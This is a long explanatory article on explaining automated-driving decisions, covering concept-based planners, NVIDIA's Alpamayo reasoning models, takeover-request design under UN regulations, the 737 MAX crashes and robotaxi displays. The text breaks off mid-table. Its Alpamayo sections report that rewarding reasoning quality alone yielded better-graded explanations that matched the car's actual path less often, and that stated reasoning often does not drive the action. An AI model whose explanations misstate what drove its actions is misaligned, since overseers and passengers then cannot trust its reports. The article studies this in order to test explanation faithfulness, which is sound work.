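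In the cyclist test, the concept's probability stayed below 1%, and the driver responded by engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds. The analysis that traced the braking to the backup system also found that the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and that the paths it chose would have hit the rider. The low probability was a good reason for suspicion, but it could not have established these problems by itself.

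### What the studies with people measured

Kenny and colleagues also recreated the three situations online for 120 people. One group received CW-Net's explanations, and a control group received generic ones. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 in the control group, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

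The Rundown describes two online studies from the final paper, which appeared in *Nature* on September 2, 2026. One had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other analysed data from 99 participants who passed attention checks, and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers report that explanations improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, including during surprising events in the 99-person study.

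A person was driving the car in the public-road recordings used for the 99-person study, so the planner's concepts can't have caused the car's movements. The study is evidence that people can use the concepts to anticipate what a car will do. That is useful, but a display can help with prediction merely because its readings tend to rise before the car brakes. The evidence for CW-Net's faithfulness comes from its architecture and from direct tests of the planner. The studies also don't establish whether the display prevents crashes.

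### Driving models that write out their reasoning

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, generates text about the scene and outputs a path. A typical sentence might be "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". These sentences are far easier to read than a table of costs or concept probabilities.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a prominent family of these models. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists three as of August 2026: Alpamayo 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super. NVIDIA says the largest, 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, with 32 billion in the part that reasons and 2 billion in the part that generates the path.

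NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained an early version of the model on 700,000 video segments, each with a short "chain of causation" that links a driving decision to its causes. Annotators chose each decision from a fixed list that included yielding and changing lanes. They could cite only causes visible in the two seconds before the decision, so they could not explain braking by something that happened later. People labelled roughly a tenth of the data, and other AI models labelled the rest.

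Annotators infer all of these labels from recordings. An annotator who sees a driver slow down near a pedestrian will write that the driver slowed for the pedestrian, which is probably right but not certain. A model trained to imitate the labels learns to write what a careful observer would write about a scene, but this training doesn't require the text to describe the model's own computation.

The training had three stages:

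1. The model learned to output paths, as 64 future points with an acceleration and a curvature for each. A separate component learned to turn these into smooth paths, using the images, the car's recent motion and the reasoning text.
2. The model learned to imitate the labelled reasoning and the recorded paths together.
3. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several answers and training favours those with higher rewards, adjusted both outputs. Another AI model scored the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the reference text. Further rewards covered the quality of the path and its agreement with the text.

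NVIDIA's software measures agreement by converting the path into simple actions, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and comparing them with the intended behaviour it extracts from the text. A pair scores 1 if speed and steering both match and 0 otherwise, including when the software can't interpret the text. The results below are for a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

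| Training | Reasoning score (0–5) | Agreement between text and path | Average path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m |

Rewarding only good reasoning produced explanations that the grader scored much higher but that matched the car's path less often. Anyone who read only the explanations would have thought the model had improved. The reward for agreement between explanation and path fixed much of the mismatch and also brought the paths closer to those of human drivers.

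The reasoning text takes time to produce. On the hardware NVIDIA tested, generating 40 reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) took 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each decision. At 50 km/h, the car travels about a metre in those 70 milliseconds. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) is about fitting such models into a car's computer.

### Why agreement is not causation

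An agreement of 0.85 means that the text and the path usually match, but it doesn't show that the text produced the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* points out that a model may generate both from the same visual features, in which case the text explains the action after the fact. For example, if the camera images contain a pedestrian, one part of the model may generate "slow for the pedestrian" while another part plans to slow down, and the path would be the same without the sentence.

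Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the text. They let each of four models generate its reasoning, replaced that reasoning with an altered version, and had the model produce a new path from the same images. Some edits changed the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. As a control, they paraphrased the original. The effect of an edit T is

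Δ = d(T) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the average distance between the new path and the original one. To give the results a scale, Manalu and colleagues also blanked out the cameras and measured how far the path moved.

A separate check tested whether the models' unedited paths ended on the side, left or right, that the text had named. The table gives both results for three models on the same set of driving events. The last two columns are percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras.

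| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Rewriting the decision | Deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's reasoning agreed best with its path, but its path was also the least sensitive to the meaning of that reasoning. Deleting the reasoning had a larger effect than reversing the decision in it, so the path seems to depend more on having some text there than on having the right text. The reasoning and the path probably match because both follow from the same scene and driving instruction. The fourth model, ORION, also reacted more to missing text than to changed meaning. Editing its text to give the opposite direction changed its path no more than paraphrasing the text did.

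Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Changing the decision in the text moved its path by an average of 0.64 metres, and by about 2.1 metres at the far end, so the meaning of the text clearly has some influence. But deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model can apparently find its path without any reasoning.

The 46% figure may look worse than it is, because Manalu and colleagues took the direction from the path's end point. NVIDIA defines a nudge as a temporary shift, so a car that moves right around a truck and returns to the middle of its lane ends up on neither side. On a bend, the road determines where the path ends. The result still means that the word "left" or "right" in the text is a poor guide to where the car will be a few seconds later.

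This result doesn't contradict NVIDIA's figure of 0.85 either. NVIDIA scored speed as well as steering, on a much smaller model, and used the agreement reward. Manalu and colleagues tested a version of Alpamayo-R1 that had not gone through reinforcement learning. They also tested Alpamayo-1.5, which had, and its direction results were no better. Alpamayo 2 Super was not among the four models they tested.

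In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with rationales for incompatible actions, and its path did not change. But they ran this test on only one scene. Manalu and colleagues found that the text had a small but measurable influence across 349 driving events, so theirs is the better estimate.

Chembu and colleagues' main experiment covered 13 models and 7,285 questions about which objects in a scene affected the car and what would happen if they changed. Models that answered more questions correctly did not predict paths more accurately (the correlation was −0.1). Alpamayo-1.5 got 36.9% right, less than the 45.8% expected from guessing, partly because answers the software couldn't parse counted as wrong. A general-purpose model with the same language component got 70.6% right. A developer therefore can't infer good driving from good answers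 about a scene, or the reverse.

### When the text is true but has no effect

An explanation can give the real reason for an action even if its text had no effect on the action. If the car slows because of a pedestrian, "slowing for pedestrian" is faithful even if the planner never used those words. Editing the text therefore tests only whether the written reasoning affects what the car does. To test whether the pedestrian caused the car to slow, the engineer has to rerun the scene without the pedestrian and check whether the car still slows.

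Manalu and colleagues also removed the object that a model had named, using image-editing software to erase it from every camera view along with its shadow and reflections. They discarded edits that left traces, such as the glow of a missing car's tail lights. The models' new reasoning consistently dropped the missing object, which is encouraging, but the path did not always follow the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated "nudge right", with a stopped truck as the reason. After the edit, it generated "nudge left", with a vehicle entering from the right as the reason, but the path stayed about the same.

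For a passenger, it may be enough that the object named in the explanation was the real cause of the car's action. An engineer should still care whether the text affects the car's path. If it doesn't, the two may no longer match in situations unlike the training data.

Some developers try to make a model's stated reasoning affect what the car does. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a model that proposes a series of actions, then reasons about whether they are safe and revises them before the car moves. Its path accuracy improved by up to 17.6%, but better driving doesn't prove that the stated reasons are the real ones. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) examined this kind of "what if" reasoning and found that it did not enable a model to pick out the causal factors selectively.

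### A test procedure

An engineer can run the following test before putting explanations on a screen. Assessors can also use it to check the reasons a maker offers under IEEE 7001, if the maker gives them access to the software.

1. Write down the prediction before running anything. For the woman at the crossing, it might be: "Without her, the planned speed after three seconds will be at least 45 km/h instead of 30."
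2. Check in the log that the planner, and not a backup system, issued the brake command. Then run the unaltered recording several times on the same software version. Many learned planners use random numbers, so this step measures how much the path varies by itself.
3. Change the stated reason and nothing else. Depending on the system, this means removing the woman from every camera image or from the object list, setting a concept's value close to zero, or reversing the decision in the text.
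4. Make a control change of the same kind. Remove a parked car that the explanation doesn't mention, change an unrelated concept by a similar amount, or paraphrase the text.
5. Subtract the effect of the control from the effect of the real change. The explanation passes if the remainder goes in the predicted direction, is as large as predicted and exceeds the normal variation.
6. Repeat this on a few hundred scenes that the developer did not select, and report how many explanations passed. If an explanation fails, check for a second sufficient cause, such as a red light, before calling it false.

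Suppose the car plans a speed of 30 km/h with the unaltered recording. Removing the parked car raises the planned speed to 31 km/h, and removing the woman raises it to 49. Paraphrasing the written reasoning leaves the speed at 30 km/h, and reversing the decision in it raises the speed to 32. Removing the woman therefore adds 18 km/h more than removing the parked car, while reversing the written decision adds only 2 km/h more than paraphrasing. The developer can truthfully display "slowing for pedestrian" in this scene, but shouldn't describe the written reasoning as how the car decided to slow down.

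## Designing the display for a person who must take over

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling on a motorway at 130 km/h. The driver is watching a film on the centre screen, and the car is approaching roadworks it can't handle.

The display has to show who is driving, then show that the car is nearing its limits, then request a takeover, and finally confirm that the driver has control. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to stop safely by itself. Designers should work in the same order, because a takeover request will confuse a driver who thought they were already driving.

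### Who is in control

Mode confusion is a driver's mistaken belief about which system is on or what it will do. It is a particular risk in a car with both Level 2 assistance and a Level 3 ADS, because the two can feel the same to the driver, but only the ADS allows the driver to look away from the road.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on motorways at up to 130 km/h. While the system is active, the car must show a steering wheel or vehicle symbol with "A" or "AUTO", or an equivalent standard symbol. It must also give a second signal that the driver can see out of the corner of an eye, such as a light on the steering wheel rim. Both stay on until the system is off. If the system turns off without an audible takeover request first, the car must make a sound.

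The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires a Level 2 system's status display to be clearly different from that of any ADS in the same car.

Two further rules in Regulation 157 deal with less obvious kinds of confusion. When the ADS turns off, the car must not switch automatically to continuous assistance such as lane centring, because a driver who had just taken over might feel the wheel moving and assume that the ADS was still on. Under the second rule, a firm press on the brake pedal starts a takeover request, and the system keeps steering until the driver takes hold of the wheel. Many drivers expect a tap on the brake to cancel the system, as it does with cruise control, but that would leave no one steering if the driver's hands were off the wheel.

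### Drivers who trust the car too much

A driver can know which mode is on and still stop watching the road. Regulation 171 warns that this overreliance grows as systems improve, because a driver who rarely sees a mistake supervises less. Even trained people stop watching, as the safety operator did before the fatal Uber test-car crash in 2018.

The regulation requires the vehicle to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the first warning must come within 5 seconds, or within 10 if the driver is still watching the road. The table shows the latest permitted times for a driver who looks away and doesn't look back, and the distance the vehicle covers at a constant 130 km/h.

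| Time since looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 s | Instruct the driver to take control immediately | 469 m |
| 18 s | Begin bringing the car to a safe stop | 650 m |

Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away from the road, so a driver who studies it for five seconds to work out what the car is doing must get the same warning as one reading a phone. A Level 2 display therefore has to make sense at a glance.

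Driver-monitoring cameras can detect where a driver is looking but can't directly detect whether the driver is thinking about the road, a limit acknowledged in the regulation.

Later amendments let Level 2 systems do more. The first set, in UNECE's *UN R171* (2024), allowed them to start manoeuvres themselves and to skip some requests for the driver to hold the wheel. A second set, described in UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), covers system-initiated manoeuvres away from highways and during hands-off periods, and better driver monitoring. Norway's representative welcomed the monitoring but had reservations about the rest, which could bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each set added new uses and was not meant to fix safety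 deficiencies. According to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, UN members adopted the second set in June 2026, together with a new regulation on ADS.

Norway's objection is strong. A driver whose hands are free while the car changes lanes by itself has good reason to think the car is in charge, and must learn otherwise from a small symbol on the dashboard.

### Showing that the car is nearing its limits

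Some limits are easy to announce early. The car's map shows where the motorway ends, so the display can count down to that point. Fog and snow are harder because they reduce the sensors' reliability gradually. Regulation 171 requires a Level 2 car to inform the driver of an approaching limit with "appropriate lead time", but doesn't specify a number of seconds.

An uncertainty display continuously shows the driver how well the system is handling the situation. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simple version in a simulator. In unclear situations, the dashboard showed a schematic face with an uncertain expression. When the automation failed, drivers who had this display kept a longer time to collision, the time left before impact if speeds stay the same.

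Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013) used seven bars, one for each level, instead of a face. They put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated snowstorm and showed the bars to only one group. That group took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less, which was reasonable in a snowstorm. The bars seem to have helped them judge when they could safely look away.

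*Automation Transparency*, by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, tested a display with an animated heart that beat faster as fog reduced visibility. The 34 participants sat in a simulator for a 20-minute motorway drive and searched for targets on a tablet while the system drove through varying fog. One of the two groups had no heart display. For the other, the heart beat 50 times a minute when visibility was above about 1,000 metres and 140 times when it fell below 91 metres. The rate changed linearly in between, so it would be about 100 at 500 metres. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

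The system failed once, with seven seconds left before a collision. People with the heartbeat display took over more safely and adjusted where they looked as the uncertainty changed. But they also reported a higher workload and did worse at the tablet task. Having to keep checking the display reduces the benefit of automated driving.

A bigger obstacle to using such displays on the road is that a real car has to estimate its own reliability, and its estimate may be wrong. In the fog experiment, the researchers controlled the visibility, so the displayed heart rate was always correct. If a real car's software classified a pedestrian as a signpost with high confidence, the display would show a calm 50 beats a minute. An uncertainty display can warn of difficult conditions that the car detects, such as fog, but not of errors that it fails to detect.

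### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Regulation 157 calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the driver doesn't respond, the car must start a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It may not start this manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the request, unless there is a severe failure. At a constant 130 km/h, the car covers this distance in 10 seconds:

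130 ÷ 3.6 = 36.1 m/s

36.1 × 10 = 361 m

The car keeps driving itself throughout this period and may slow down, which would shorten the distance. During the manoeuvre it should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate, stopping takes another 36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres. From the request to a standstill, the car covers about 524 metres in 19 seconds.

When the car knows about an event in advance, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires it to request a takeover early enough that it can stop before the event if nobody takes over. A car that holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes must make the request at least 524 metres before the exit, or about 687 metres if it brakes more gently, at 2 metres per second squared.

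The car can't treat an obstacle in the road the same way. A system approved for 130 km/h only has to detect things 150 metres ahead, a distance based on braking at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate takes 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for the car to react. At a constant speed, it would hit the obstacle after 4.2 seconds. Designers can't count on someone watching a film to respond in time, so the car has to brake by itself. A takeover request is useful for roadworks that the car knows about from far away, but not for a load that has just fallen off a truck.

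Most people in experiments respond to a takeover request well within 10 seconds. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 130 km/h travels 98 metres in that time. Takeover times were longer when people were holding a device or doing a visual task, and shorter in urgent situations and when the request included sound or vibration. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. Designers have to plan for slow drivers as well as typical ones. Researchers usually stop timing when the driver first touches the wheel or a pedal, or first steers or brakes, but the driver may need longer to understand the traffic.

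### What the request should contain

Regulation 157 requires a takeover request to combine a visual signal with sound or vibration. The request must include a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and the car must immediately suspend any film or game on its own screens. Within four seconds, during which a car at full speed travels 144 metres, the request must intensify and include a physical warning such as vibration. The sound and vibration are important because the car can't suspend a film on the driver's phone.

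The regulation permits explanatory text but doesn't require a reason for the request. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) tested whether reasons help. Sixty-four students drove a simulated 12-kilometre route in a car that braked automatically for hazards such as debris and jaywalkers. About a second before it braked, one group heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"). A fourth group heard no message.

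Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard why. Hearing the reason made no difference among drivers who weren't told what the car was doing. Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" encouraged people to leave the driving to the car, even though they were still responsible for steering.

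This evidence is weaker than its frequent use in design discussions suggests. Koo and colleagues analysed six measures of driving, including collisions and speeding, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. If six independent measures are each tested at the usual 5% level, there is a 26% probability that at least one will differ significantly by chance. The drivers were also steering throughout, so none of them had to take over after doing something else, such as watching a film.

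The study's findings on feelings are even harder to use. The paper reports that people who heard both messages felt more anxious, and suggests that the longer message was too much to process. But it defines higher scores as more positive and then describes the group that scored 15.57 as feeling worse than groups that scored 11.75, so at least one of those statements must be wrong.

Including a short, specific reason in a takeover request is still sensible. A driver who sees "Take over: roadworks ahead" knows where to look first. But the reason must be correct, because a driver who looks for roadworks when the problem is a blocked sensor loses time. If the car can't identify the reason reliably, the request should leave it out.

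### Confirming the handover

A driver can hold the steering wheel without being ready to take over. During a takeover request, Regulation 157 lets the system hand over control when the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car confirms that the driver is attentive. The driver's gaze or head movement must show attention to the road ahead or the mirrors. The driver can also take over by steering firmly, or by holding the wheel while braking or accelerating.

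A driver who has just looked up from a film may pass both checks, by holding the wheel and looking ahead, before noticing the motorcycle beside the car. The status signal then goes out, and the driver is responsible for a situation they have seen for perhaps a second. An earlier takeover request gives the driver more time to look around before touching the wheel. A display could also keep highlighting the hazard for a few seconds after the handover, as long as the driver can't mistake this for a sign that the automated driving system is still on.

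The car should prepare for a failed handover before it requests one. It must continuously check that the driver is available, using at least two signs from the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking and deliberate head movement. If it can't confirm this, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. It also requests a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

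If nobody responds to the takeover request, the display must become more urgent as the minimum risk manoeuvre begins, for example by flashing the steering wheel symbol red. A car that can change lanes may stop on the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane, which can be dangerous on a fast motorway. After the stop, the ADS turns off, and the driver can't reactivate it until the next time the car is started. The hazard lights stay on, and the car can't move again without the driver. The car must also record the takeover request, its cause and the start of the manoeuvre.

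### What simulator results cannot show

Simulators let researchers stage the same dangerous failure for every driver without hurting anyone. They are good for comparing two displays, but much less reliable for predicting how many seconds a driver will need to take over on a real motorway, or how often a driver won't respond at all.

The participants know that they can't be killed, and usually that something is going to happen. In the heartbeat experiment, people practised for 30 to 40 minutes just before the test, including several emergency manoeuvres. An owner may go months between takeover requests, and by then the practice has worn off and trust has grown. To make their test more realistic, Kunze and colleagues used only one failure, but they point out that even one in 20 minutes is more than a driver would meet on the road. A study of 34 people is also too small to measure the rare driver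 who falls asleep.

Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared how 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 drivers in a Tesla Model S on a public motorway resumed control. Drivers resumed control faster on the road, but the pattern of times was similar. This gives some support to using simulators to compare designs, although the study included no emergency requests, and the car had a Level 2 system that required drivers to keep watching.

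Recent work has not closed this gap. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), which is about adapting takeover requests, again used a driving simulator. *Explainability in Automated Driving* used video and field notes from instrumented vehicles on the road, along with interviews after the drives. It describes when people look for explanations and proposes a preliminary design framework. These findings are useful for choosing what to test, but they don't establish that any particular display makes takeovers safer.

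A designer can at least check whether people understand a display before testing it in traffic. Souman, Post and colleagues (2023) developed a questionnaire for the Dutch transport ministry, which they present in *Development of a measurement scale to assess Automated Driving System HMIs* (an HMI, or human-machine interface, is the set of displays and controls). They asked 99 people to rate six dashboard pictures on 15 statements, using a scale from 1 to 7, then cut the list to nine by removing statements that largely duplicated each other. The nine cover whether the information is legible, easy to perceive, clearly presented, quick to comprehend, unclear, confusing, ambiguous or open to several meanings, and whether the person is uncertain what it means.

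Next, 23 people watched one-minute clips of a car switching between manual, assisted and automated driving. Each switch had a good and a bad version. The good one gave a specific reason, used colours consistently and had sounds that matched the picture. The questionnaire reliably distinguished the two. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (*Clear and Unambiguous HMIs*, 2025) tested the questionnaire in a driving simulator and added designs of intermediate quality. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, a presentation to UN regulators reported that the questionnaire could also distinguish clear from unclear designs in tests with 38 participants.

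The questionnaire has no passing score yet. In the first survey, even the lowest-rated dashboard averaged 4.40, above the midpoint of the scale, so a new display that scores 5 may be mediocre. Souman and colleagues recommend establishing a benchmark display. They also stress that the questionnaire measures what people perceive and understand, not what they do. A driver might rate a takeover request as completely clear and still respond too late.

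### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, automation acted while the pilots lacked the information to understand it. Boeing had added software called MCAS to adjust how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

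On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots raised it with switches on their control columns, but MCAS could reactivate five seconds after they released the switches. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A similar failure on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 killed 157 people in March 2019.

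The Lion Air pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS, and no light or message in the cockpit indicated that it was active. The wheels beside the pilots turned whenever the stabiliser moved, but they also turn in normal flight. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to have an alert for disagreement between the two sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not bought. The pilots had a shaking control column and warnings that their airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The faulty sensor caused all of these, and none indicated a problem with the stabiliser.

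A takeover procedure has to be physically possible when someone needs it. After the first crash, Boeing and the American aviation regulator sent airlines guidance for dealing with this failure, but the instructions helped less than one might expect. The Ethiopian crew switched off the stabiliser's electric motor as instructed, but then could not turn the wheel by hand at the speed they were flying.

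Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would respond to the stabiliser moving unexpectedly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these tests had not simulated a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the other alarms it would have set off. A carmaker could make the same mistake if it tests its takeover request in an otherwise quiet simulated cabin.

The flight data recorder had stored both sensor readings and kept the automatic stabiliser commands separate from the pilots' own, so investigators could see each nose-down command from MCAS and each correction by the crew. It also held data from the aircraft's previous flight, on which another crew had met the same fault, switched off the electric motor and landed safely. Only the cockpit voice recorder, which divers recovered in January 2019, showed that the first officer was searching the handbook for the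 checklist on unreliable airspeed while MCAS was moving the stabiliser.

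## Informing passengers, remote staff and other road users

A robotaxi passenger can't steer or brake. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, its passengers can start the ride, call a support agent, and press a "Pull over" button that makes the car look for a safe place to stop. To use that button well, a passenger needs to know whether the car is waiting for a pedestrian or stuck. Remote staff and pedestrians also need to know what the car is about to do.

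### What the passenger's screen shows

Waymo's screens show a simplified picture of what the sensors detect, along with short messages. If the car stays stopped longer than usual, the screen may display "yielding to pedestrians" and show where the pedestrians are (Waymo, 2019). An early version that Fortune (2017) described also highlighted the crosswalk and drew the cones in a construction zone.

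The designers drew nearby vehicles as simple shapes but gave pedestrians and cyclists more detail, because they found that passengers care most about whether the car is aware of people. According to Google Design, a white line under pedestrians and a blue one under cyclists show that the car can tell them apart, and a green path shows where it is heading.

Waymo (2021) described the screens as sharing what its system is "thinking and seeing". They show much of what the system detects, but only the results of its reasoning. They omit the probabilities behind each label and forecast, the rejected paths and their scores, and which system applied the brakes. Most passengers don't need these details. A bigger problem is that passengers can't check whether the message gives the real cause of the stop.

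Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) describes redesigned screens for the Ojai, a vehicle built for ride-hailing. The vehicle has three screens, whose content depends on which seats are occupied, and a Calm Mode that dims a screen and shows very little trip information. Passengers can also talk to Google's Gemini, which adjusts the temperature, answers general questions and passes on requests to pull over. Gemini has no access to real-time driving data, so it can at best guess why the car has just braked and can't provide the "why did you just do that?" function that IEEE 7001 describes.

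### Trust, perceived safety and understanding

Researchers measure trust by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I can rely on the highly automated vehicle". They measure perceived safety by asking how relaxed or anxious people feel. Measuring whether people understand what the car did and why requires a test with right and wrong answers.

Passengers' trust is calibrated when it matches the car's reliability. In the invented ratings below, passengers rate their trust from 0 to 100 in two situations, one that the car handles well and one in which it often fails to detect cyclists.

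| | Car handles it well | Car handles it badly | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Display A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Display B | 80 | 40 | 60 |

A study that reported only average trust would favour display A, even though its passengers trust the car as much when they shouldn't as when they should. Passengers with display B know when to be wary, but their average trust doesn't change.

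Designers can easily build display A by accident. When Waymo's early minivan prepared to turn right, the view on the screen swung to the left, as a human driver's head would, to signal that the car was checking for oncoming traffic. But the car's sensors cover all directions all the time, and the view would swing whether or not the software had detected an approaching car. The movement can reassure passengers without showing them what the car has detected.

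Human-sounding messages can have a similar effect. The review by Tekkesinoglu and colleagues describes an experiment by Ruijten and colleagues (2018) that used commentary such as "We're on a cobbled road with pedestrians, I'm slowing down." People rated the system as more intelligent and appealing when it was made to seem more human, but they learn nothing more about the decision from a friendlier voice.

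Several other experiments show trust and understanding changing separately:

- Omeiza and colleagues (2021) found that explanations of causes made people better at tasks such as predicting the vehicle's actions, but did not directly increase their trust. Explanations of why the car did *not* do something else helped understanding most.
- Colley and colleagues (2021) found that detailed overlays on the windscreen improved understanding without significantly changing trust.
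- Colley and colleagues (2024) found that showing planned and predicted paths significantly increased trust, while people's overall view of the vehicle's abilities stayed the same.
- Ha and colleagues (2020) found that explanations naming a cause produced the most trust in low-risk scenes. In high-risk scenes, people preferred no explanation.

Tekkesinoglu and colleagues report that people trust a vehicle more if it explains an action before taking it than if it does so afterwards. However, constant explanations in ordinary traffic soon overwhelm people.

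### Six rides with visible mistakes

Most display studies last a single session, but passengers may use the same service every day. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) followed 50 people in the United States for three days. Each morning and evening, the participants watched an eight-minute video of a drive through Ulm, Germany, presented as a ride in an automated vehicle.

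Neural networks coloured the vehicles blue, pedestrians and cyclists red, and traffic signs yellow. Icons above pedestrians' heads showed whether they were likely to cross. The researchers left the networks' mistakes in, so viewers could see how unreliable the detections and forecasts were.

Average trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, on a scale from 1 to 5, an increase of about half a standard deviation. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to 3. The vehicle's average predictability rating rose from 3.83 to 4.05 out of 5. Mental workload and self-rated awareness of the situation did not change significantly.

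These increases may have little to do with the overlays. Every participant saw the overlays and took six uneventful rides along the same route, so the study can't separate the two effects. It also didn't test understanding. The predictability score comes from agreement with statements such as "I was able to understand why things happened", and people can agree with that even if they misunderstood what happened.

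The written comments are more useful to a designer. Of the 25 people who left any, 10 complained about incorrect overlays. One viewer saw a statue marked as a person, and another noticed that the system had missed several people at a bus stop. Nine found the colours and flickering distracting, and one of them reported headaches. People also wanted to see where the car was about to go, which the overlays didn't show.

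A designer could stop an icon from flickering by holding each label for a second or so. Passengers would probably trust the car more, but they would know less about how uncertain its forecast was. Jansen and colleagues argue that displays should stay simple but still represent uncertainty accurately. One compromise is to highlight every detected pedestrian steadily and show a single "unsure" icon when the forecast keeps changing.

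### What passengers ask and what they learn

In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) began by finding out what passengers want to know. They showed 17 people six 30-second driving videos, four of which contained a crash or near-crash. The participants then typed questions to the "car", and a hidden researcher answered them.

They asked more than 300 questions, of which only 15.5% were about the vehicle's status and surroundings, such as "Did you see the other car try to merge?" A screen that shows detected objects can answer many of those. It helps much less with the 18.5% asked to diagnose what had happened, or with another 18.5% that challenged the car's decisions. A further 23.9% were about putting things right after an incident ("Was anyone hurt?"), and 23.3% were about how such vehicles work in general.

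In a second experiment, 83 other people watched six crashes and near-crashes. They received no explanation, a written explanation, a chatbot that answered questions, or both, and then took a multiple-choice quiz about each scene.

| Explanation | Median quiz score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.74 |
| Chatbot only | 58.33 |
| Written explanation only | 65.07 |
| Written explanation and chatbot | 65.07 |

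Both groups given the written explanation did significantly better than the group given no explanation. The chatbot alone made no significant difference, although about 95% of its answers about the scenes were correct. Only 42% of the questions in that group were about the scene. People who have just watched a confusing event may not know what to ask, so a car should give a short explanation first and answer questions afterwards.

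Unlike the Ulm study, this one tested understanding, but the test favoured the written explanations. Molaei and colleagues drew both the explanations and the quiz answers from the same expert notes, so some of the improvement may be simple recall. The videos also showed human drivers, including one who crashed after looking away to rummage in the glove compartment. Experts who had studied the recordings supplied the reasons, whereas an automated car would have to produce them from its own data, and they might not reflect how it made its decisions.

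The chatbot, which used a 2022 version of GPT-3, answered only about 50 to 60% of general questions correctly. Today's models would do much better. The chatbot answered questions about the scenes well only because it had a description of each one, which Gemini lacks in a Waymo car.

### One request for remote assistance

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how their remote assistance works. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, gives Aurora's answers, and Motional's reply describes a typical request:

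1. The car meets unusual traffic controls in a pick-up and drop-off area. It stops safely and sends a request with some context and a proposed plan.
2. The remote worker looks at the view from the outside cameras and other exterior sensors. The worker can't see or hear the cabin.
3. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked area.
4. The car checks its surroundings again at the moment of moving. If there is an object in its path, it doesn't go.

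The tool at Zoox, another robotaxi company, also shows the vehicle's planned actions, so a worker can notice a bad plan as well as a missed object.

The companies differ in what they let remote staff do. The table summarises five of the replies to Markey.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Can they move the vehicle directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | No |
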